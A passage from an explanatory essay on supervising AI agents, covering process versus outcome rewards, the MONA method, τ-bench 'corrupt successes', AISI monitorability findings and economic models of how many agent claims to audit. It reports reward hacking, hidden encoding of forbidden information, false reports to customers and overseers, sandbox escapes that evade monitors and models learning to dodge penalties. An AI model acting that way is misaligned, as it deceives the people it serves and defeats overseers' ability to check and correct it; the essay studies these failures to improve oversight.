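The size of that gap is uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The second copy's error rate was 7.9 percent if both checkers had to see a mistake and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict whether a solution's final answer would be right. Its judgments of individual steps matched people's step-by-step marks 85 percent of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. They suspect this is because recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When they trained the solver with this reward model instead of directly on correct answers, the share of correct solutions that contained faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. So outcome labels can produce something close to process supervision, at least in maths, where a wrong step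 usually spoils the answer. They don't expect this to hold as well elsewhere, since manipulating a user, for example, can raise the user's reported satisfaction.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. For each test problem, a reward model trained on these labels picked one of many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. Its pick was correct for 78.2 percent of a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. On recent science and maths exams, its pick was correct 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

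The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions. Process supervision still produced the better reward model. But they did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that step labels help in choosing among solutions, but they don't show what a model would learn to do if it were trained to earn good labels.

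Outcome supervision was cheaper because a program can mark a final answer, while Lightman and colleagues had no simple way to automate marking the steps. Developers have since moved towards verifiable outcome rewards, in which a program checks an answer, runs tests or queries a database. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, was trained mainly with these rewards. The training tasks Barber and Denain describe, each sold with its own grader, extend this approach to agents.

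Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. Maths problems come close to having such a measure, but many agent tasks don't, because agents can pass the check by cheating.

### One step at a time

Adding rewards for good steps doesn't prevent gaming if the model also learns from the final result, because it can learn steps that look good and set up a high score later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed breaking the connection between the steps and that later score in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

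Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a at step i that maximizes:

r(sᵢ, a) + expected sum of γʲ⁻ⁱ × r(sⱼ, aⱼ) over all later steps j

MONA favours the action that maximizes:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, r is the reward at a step, and γ is again the discount factor. MONA splits the reward into the immediate reward, rᴵ, and the overseer's approval, rᴬ, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but its foresight comes from the overseer's predictions rather than the rewards the plan later earns.

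Suppose the hotel's agent can either search for a quiet room or move the noise meter into a cupboard. The overseer doesn't realize that moving the meter is tampering, but sees little use in it and gives it an approval of 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the search. The next day the agent gets a reward of 1 if the meter shows "quiet", which happens 60 percent of the time after a search and 95 percent of the time after moving the meter. Ignoring the discount, the search is worth 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 under ordinary training and moving the meter is worth 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05, so the agent learns to tamper. Under MONA, only the approvals of 0.3 and 0.1 count, so the agent learns to search.

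MONA protects only against tricks that need more than one step. It doesn't help if the agent can edit the meter's reading in the same step that earns the reward. Overseers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and it may have learned bad habits elsewhere in its training.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three simulated settings. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let later rewards reinforce earlier steps.

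In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which a trivial program could pass. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate, better set of tests. Training with MONA improved its results on those tests, though it earned a lower reward. The starting point was artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

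In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, nationality made no difference, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

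The monitor probably didn't cause the hiding. When the researchers mistakenly reversed its penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject. Still, the experiment shows that a step can pass inspection while carrying hidden information that changes the result.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. The task was supposed to end when a camera detected the first block falling in. Agents that planned far enough ahead covered the camera and pushed in both blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the researchers added errors to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do well, but at some planning horizons they still performed well without tampering.

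A fourth setting, in which two bidders could have colluded across a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

MONA reduces performance because it rules out good strategies that people can't foresee, along with bad ones. In 2016, for example, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseers somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

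MONA's creators didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it. Agents have since become much more capable, and one tried to break into its testers' systems, so that advice may be out of date.

### Foresight or hindsight

MONA depends on keeping observed consequences out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each rewritten application and used its result as the approval. Reward hacking returned because the trained model learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summary.

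Asking better forecasters can cause a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who relies on a prediction market to judge the rewritten applications. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the application without knowing the reason for their prediction. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that overseers should often predict for themselves how useful an action will be, even if others could predict its score more accurately.

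RLHS, by contrast, collects ratings after people learn the simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice. It reduced false claims to shoppers, which doesn't conflict with the MONA results. A chatbot makes a false claim about a television in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't fix single-step faults like flattery. The chatbots also had no chance to interfere with the later rating.

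Choosing between the methods involves a tradeoff when an agent works through a long task and can affect how people measure its results. Overseers who judge actions by their predicted effects will reject some good actions and approve some bad ones, while those who judge by observed results will reward some that the agent has only made to look good. The choice depends on which error is larger. Suppose training on predictions raises an agent's true value from 0 to 60, while training on observed results raises its measured value to 90 but its true value to only 50. Training on predictions is then better, although anyone comparing the measured values would probably choose training on observed results.

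To decide between the two methods, a developer could train one copy of a model with each on the same long tasks, then compare the copies' effects using a measurement that neither was trained on. The separate tests in the coding experiment did this on a small scale, and MONA did better. Farquhar and colleagues left the comparison in realistic settings to future work.

Greater ability doesn't clearly favour either method. A more capable agent finds more good actions that its overseer can't recognise as good, but also more ways to influence the measurement. The choice also depends on the stakes. An agent that schedules hotel cleaning can safely learn from some bad results, but for one that manages a hospital's records, avoiding one disaster may be worth many missed improvements.

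### Right records, wrong steps

An agent's run can reach the correct end state and still contain serious faults. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs that had passed τ-bench, a customer-service test. They gave GPT-5 the company's policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, and asked it to look for six kinds of violation, including breaking the policy, misstating it, giving the customer wrong data, and claiming actions the agent hadn't taken. They call a passing run with any violation a "corrupt success".

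| Agent's model | Retail runs passed | Passed without a violation | Airline runs passed | Passed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model, 27 to 78 percent of passes were corrupt successes. Counting violations also changed the ranking, since Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks only when violations were ignored. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. The flags are therefore fairly trustworthy, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

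In one run, a customer complaining about a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but told the human staff taking over the case that the customer was a Gold member. The test passed the run because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In real use, the staff might have granted compensation that the customer wasn't entitled to.

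Another run had two faults. The agent changed a traveller's booking correctly, but said that the connecting flight left at 5 p.m. when the airline's system had returned 11 p.m. It also switched to the traveller's gift card without asking again when the traveller's chosen payment method failed. An outcome check could catch the wrong time by comparing what the agent told the traveller with the final booking, but only someone who examined the steps would find the missing consent, because the gift card was the payment method the test expected.

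The 27 to 78 percent range only partly measures what outcome supervision misses. Many of the violations were false statements to customers, which a broader outcome check could include. Of GPT-5's 32 flagged airline runs, 13 involved breaking the policy. Cao and colleagues also disqualified a run for any violation, however small.

Reading the steps also exposed faults in the test. In one task, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a non-refundable ticket, then offered a new flight for $186. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book the flight. The test passed the run, but would have failed it if the agent had made this legitimate booking.

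Other studies also found many procedural violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them. *MANTRA* (2026) generated 285 tasks with detailed checks on procedure, and none of the six models tested came close to full compliance.

Some of these violations may be harmless, such as doing a sum correctly without the required calculator. But a broken rule can predict later harm. If an agent books flights without asking for confirmation and 95 percent of customers would have said yes, an outcome check will usually find nothing wrong. Over 1,000 bookings, though, about 50 customers will get a flight they would have declined.

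### Reasoning that leaves no text

Cao and colleagues could find these faults because the agents left a record of their messages and tool calls. Visible reasoning can add evidence of what an agent was planning, but that evidence is becoming less complete. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK's AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

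One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. An overseer who checks each written step can't check reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Uesato and colleagues had warned in 2022 that even written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the model.

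Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to do so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The test measured whether models can do this, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

This is a bigger problem for overseers who read reasoning than for those who use MONA, because MONA overseers can base their approval on what the agent does at each step. But as models do more unwritten thinking between actions, overseers have less explanation to use when judging whether an unfamiliar action will help.

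Monitoring only an agent's actions also has weaknesses. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards turned off.

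AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one AI agent to review both the actions and the reasoning of another, alongside ordinary security monitoring. In the sandbox results, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This suggests that developers can also give the monitor more to notice by making harmful acts require more steps.

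## Deciding which checks to pay for

A hotel company could read every transcript from its AI support agent, query every booking and phone every guest after checkout. Doing all of this might cost more than the agent saves, so the company has to choose which checks to run. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, because employers, insurers and lenders also have to judge people whose actions or circumstances they can't fully see. Their results apply to AI agents only to the extent that the assumptions behind those results hold for agents too.

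### Whether a check adds information

Suppose an employer can see a result x, such as how long a machine runs, but not the effort a that a worker put into maintaining it. Luck also affects x. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when the employer should also use a second signal, y. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y has this form for every level of effort:

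f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in h, which doesn't contain y, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Holmstrom proved that a contract using y can make both the employer and the worker better off if and only if y is informative.

The proof assumes that the worker dislikes both effort and risk, that the signal is free, and that the contract can take any form. It also assumes that the worker has a single best response to the old contract, between the least and the most effort possible, and that effort can change how likely an outcome is but not whether it is possible. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the exceptions that arise when a mathematical shortcut in the proof fails require an unlikely coincidence.

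In Holmstrom's example, a machine can break because of a part the repairman maintains or a part he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failure was outside his control. A developer could likewise use an airline's outage log to avoid penalizing a booking agent for reservations the airline lost. But if an agent ends every run with "Done" whatever happened, the grader should ignore the message because it adds no information.

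The result shows only that an informative signal has some value, which may be negligible, while real checks cost money. A model in training also has no wage and no dislike of risk, so the closest parallel is that a noisy score makes it harder to identify which actions helped during training.

### Effort goes where the score is

Holmstrom's worker decides only how hard to work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the worker several tasks and found that rewarding a measurable one can do harm. In one case, a building contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and working carefully, which the customer can't. The model assumes that:

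- pay rises in a straight line with measured performance
- attention to one task uses up attention for the other
- the contractor willingly does a certain amount of work without a bonus
- a job done with no care is worth nothing

The best contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This doesn't contradict the 1979 result, because a contractor on a fixed fee is equally happy with several ways of dividing the work they do willingly, and the form of the contract is restricted.

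In less extreme cases a bonus can be worthwhile. If the measure is perfectly accurate and both tasks get some effort, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the customer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, which comes from the contractor's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and the ratio is 0.5, the formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the customer shouldn't offer a bonus.

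In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this argument to AI training. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the grader scores only some of them. The agent behaves as if a scored quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unscored one had weight (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's true importance, r is the weight the grader gives it, and λ is how strongly the grader drives the agent's behaviour.

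Suppose two qualities matter equally, the grader scores only one, at its true weight, λ is 0.5, and each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort would be best, but the agent puts 80 percent into the scored quality.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the number of pairs of tools that can interact outgrows the budget for checking them. This assumes that each interaction needs its own check, but ThinkingBox's comparison of whole databases can catch unwanted changes from any combination of tools, as long as they appear in the database.

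### Checking some reports and not others

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied when to pay to learn the truth. In the paper's model, a borrower's project earns a random amount that only the borrower sees. An audit costs money but always reveals the true amount, and the borrower and lender agree in advance when to audit.

If a contract must either always or never require an audit for a given amount of earnings, the best contract requires one only when earnings fall below some threshold. Above it, the borrower pays a fixed sum. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, with bankruptcy as the audit. The proof assumes that the borrower dislikes risk and, when every audit costs the same, that the lender doesn't mind it.

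The lender audits reports of low earnings because a dishonest borrower gains by making them. A booking agent that scores points for completed bookings gains by claiming success, so its overseer should audit claims of success. If the grader stops penalizing failures, the overseer has to check reported failures too, as Cursor found when Composer made invalid tool calls to avoid bad scores.

A cheap check can also help decide when to pay for an expensive one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer whose AI provider might secretly use a cheaper model. In one contract, the customer first checks the length of each answer and pays the provider 3 cents if it is over 250 characters. A person compares each shorter answer with a reference answer, and the provider gets 47 cents if the person prefers its answer. The customer gains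 14 percent more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the first check. That figure is calculated from benchmark data and assumes a good answer is worth $2, and the paper concerns paying providers rather than training agents.

In a second case, about bug fixes, the best policy depended on the price of tests. When tests are cheap, the customer should run more after a perfect first result. At higher prices, it should run more only after a complete failure, and at the highest prices it should never run more.

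### How many claims to audit

Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than auditing every low report, because the threat of an audit can keep the borrower honest at a lower cost. An overseer who uses random audits then has to decide how many are enough.

Suppose a false claim of success gains g if it escapes and loses L if an audit exposes it, while an honest admission of failure scores 0. The overseer audits a share p of claims, and an audit detects a falsehood with probability d. The average score of a false claim is:

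(1 − p × d) × g − p × d × L

False claims don't pay when this is negative, which happens when:

p × d > g ÷ (g + L)

If g is 1 and L is 9, the right-hand side is 0.1. An overseer whose audits detect half of false claims then has to audit more than 20 percent of claims. If audits detect only one false claim in ten, even auditing every claim isn't enough. Customers who can see the result provide extra audits, which may explain why agents in the telecom tasks seldom falsely claimed success.

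The necessary audit rate also depends on the score for admitting failure. If an admission scores s instead of 0, the condition becomes p × d > (g − s) ÷ (g + L). Penalizing admissions by 1 point doubles the rate to 40 percent, while rewarding them with half a point cuts it to 10 percent. But if the reward is too large, the agent may learn to give up on tasks it could have finished.

The model fits reinforcement learning fairly well, because training favours behaviour that scores well on average. However, in the model, a rare, large penalty is equivalent to a frequent, small one, whereas an AI agent in training learns only from the audits that actually happen.

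Suppose 20 of an agent's 64 attempts at a task contain false claims. If L is 9 and each false claim has a 10 percent chance of exposure, all 20 go undetected about 12 percent of the time. If L is 99, a 1 percent chance of exposure is enough in theory, but all 20 go undetected about 82 percent of the time. When that happens, training on the group reinforces every one of them.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) varied the frequency of audits while keeping the expected penalty constant, and found a similar pattern. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised the trained model's win rate with a judge by 3.9 percentage points. With severe audits of 2 percent of outputs, the win rate was 67.2 percent, barely above the 66.6 percent with no audits. Random audits were about as efficient as targeted ones.

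The inequality also assumes that the agent can't tell when an audit is coming, which is doubtful for models that recognize tests. Suppose the agent recognizes half of the audits, behaves honestly in those, and never mistakes ordinary work for an audit. The required audit rate then rises from 20 to about 33 percent.

Penalties can also lower d by teaching agents to hide misbehavior. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models that lost reward whenever a monitor flagged them learned to evade the monitor. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the necessary audit rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent, and an overseer who still assumes the old value will audit too little. Overseers therefore need to keep measuring d, for example by planting known false claims among the real ones.

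Once developers stop training an agent, audits can't change its behaviour through reward, but they can still help the company correct particular mistakes and decide whether to keep using the agent.

### Before the effect or after it

An overseer also has to decide whether to check before the agent's work takes effect or afterwards. The benefits are roughly:

inspecting first = chance of a fault × share of faults the reviewer catches × loss

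checking afterwards = chance of a fault × share of faults the check finds × loss it can still prevent or reverse

High stakes increase the loss, and a skilled reviewer catches more faults. Inspection can be enough when the reviewer knows everything that matters about the setting. Reversibility and delay affect the second formula, because a late check can save little if the damage is permanent or has been growing for months. The formulas leave out false alarms and what the overseer learns from a later check about how well inspection works.

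The figures below are invented to show how the choice changes from task to task.

| Task | Expected loss with no check | Saved by inspecting first | Saved by checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 refund | $1.50 | $1.20 | $1.28 |
| A software change | $1,000 | $500 | $560 |
| A research report | $10,000 | $4,000 | $500 |
| Permanently deleting old records | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

A check's value depends on which checks the company already has. Suppose a staff review of a refund costs $2 and a database query costs a cent. The company should query the database after every $50 refund and skip the review, which would save only $1.20 on its own. The review saves more on larger refunds and, as the only check, would pay for itself above about $83. But the query already recovers most of the loss, so adding a review is worthwhile only above about $575, assuming that the two checks miss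 faults independently.

For a software change, both checks are worth doing because they find different faults. Maintainers who read code notice that a patch breaks something the tests don't cover, while real traffic can reveal that a bank sometimes replies a minute late. The company can usually restore the old version quickly, although that won't undo everything the new version did.

For **a research report**, most of the budget should go to inspection by someone who knows the subject and can open the data, because the results of acting on a report arrive late and are hard to trace back to it. Checking those results becomes more useful if the report recommends something the company can try on a small scale, as with the travel rule in 30 offices.

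When a deletion is irreversible, a skilled person should inspect the script before it runs, but making the deletion reversible is often better. If the hospital keeps deleted records for 30 days and a check during that time would prevent 90 percent of the loss, the check saves $45,000. The hospital can also deny the agent permission to delete anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that employers should restrict workers' other activities most where performance is hard to measure.

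### Joining the two kinds of check

An agent can support each claim in its report with evidence that someone else can re-run, such as the query that finds a reservation or the script and data behind a number. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which a validator spot-checks claims at random, and proposals without checkable claims are at a disadvantage.

Suppose 3 of a report's 30 claims are false. Re-running 5 claims chosen at random has a 43 percent chance of exposing at least one false claim, and re-running 10 has a 72 percent chance. If the reviewer finds one, they can send back the whole report.

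Re-running an experiment can confirm the number an agent reports, but not the agent's interpretation of it. For example, GPT-6 Astra misread its failed runs as a finding, and a second run with the same token limit would probably have failed in similar ways.

Spot checks also miss whatever the agent leaves out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) simulated a perfectly rational agent that had to report which factors influenced an answer. When the agent's reported influences determined which factors were checked, it left out 36.9 percent of the factors that mattered. It reported truthfully when the checks didn't depend on its report, and its reports were about 98 percent truthful when only a tenth of the checks were independent. Real language models adapted to the checking rule much less unless the researchers showed them the reward tables. A reviewer should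 therefore base some checks on the task rather than the agent's report, for example by picking a file at random and asking what the agent found in it.

The closest measured benefit for agents' reports comes from FaithDetector, which caught more unfaithful claims than a general question did. That experiment didn't test whether agents report more honestly when they have to attach evidence.

Staged release combines inspection with an effect check. The company inspects a change, releases it to a few customers, watches the results, and restores the old version if something goes wrong. Suppose the company has 100,000 customers and a fault affects one in 200. Releasing the change to 1 percent of customers has about a 99 percent chance of exposing the fault, and harms about 5 customers instead of 500. A fault that affects one customer in 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing at that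 stage.

These savings are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the company will notice the harm. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group first, but missed the problem because the group liked it. Restoring the old version also can't recall an email that the faulty version sent or return money that it took.

More direct evidence supports reading logs alongside scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed, especially ones where stronger agents did worse. They then gave AI judges the logs and the expected answers, but not the verdicts, and checked each flagged task by hand. Half the tasks had faults. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without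 the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

Most of that rise follows arithmetically from which tasks were removed. The figures imply that agents' rate of consistent passes on those tasks was below 2 percent, so dropping half the tasks was bound to almost double the average. How to interpret the rise therefore depends on whether the removed tasks were faulty or just hard. The hand checks suggest they were faulty, as does an earlier analysis by another group, which found many of the same faults.

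Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but in the logs, simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, one agent set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30 percent of its attempts, so its pass rate partly reflected the provider's safeguards.

Log analysis can be expensive because a strong model may have to read million-token transcripts several times. An evaluator with a fixed budget could spend the money on more test runs instead. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely provides more information than additional runs, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it in their case study. More runs of a faulty task would only have measured the wrong score more precisely. But an overseer who already trusts the task and wants to know whether an agent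 fails 1 percent or 5 percent of the time needs more runs.
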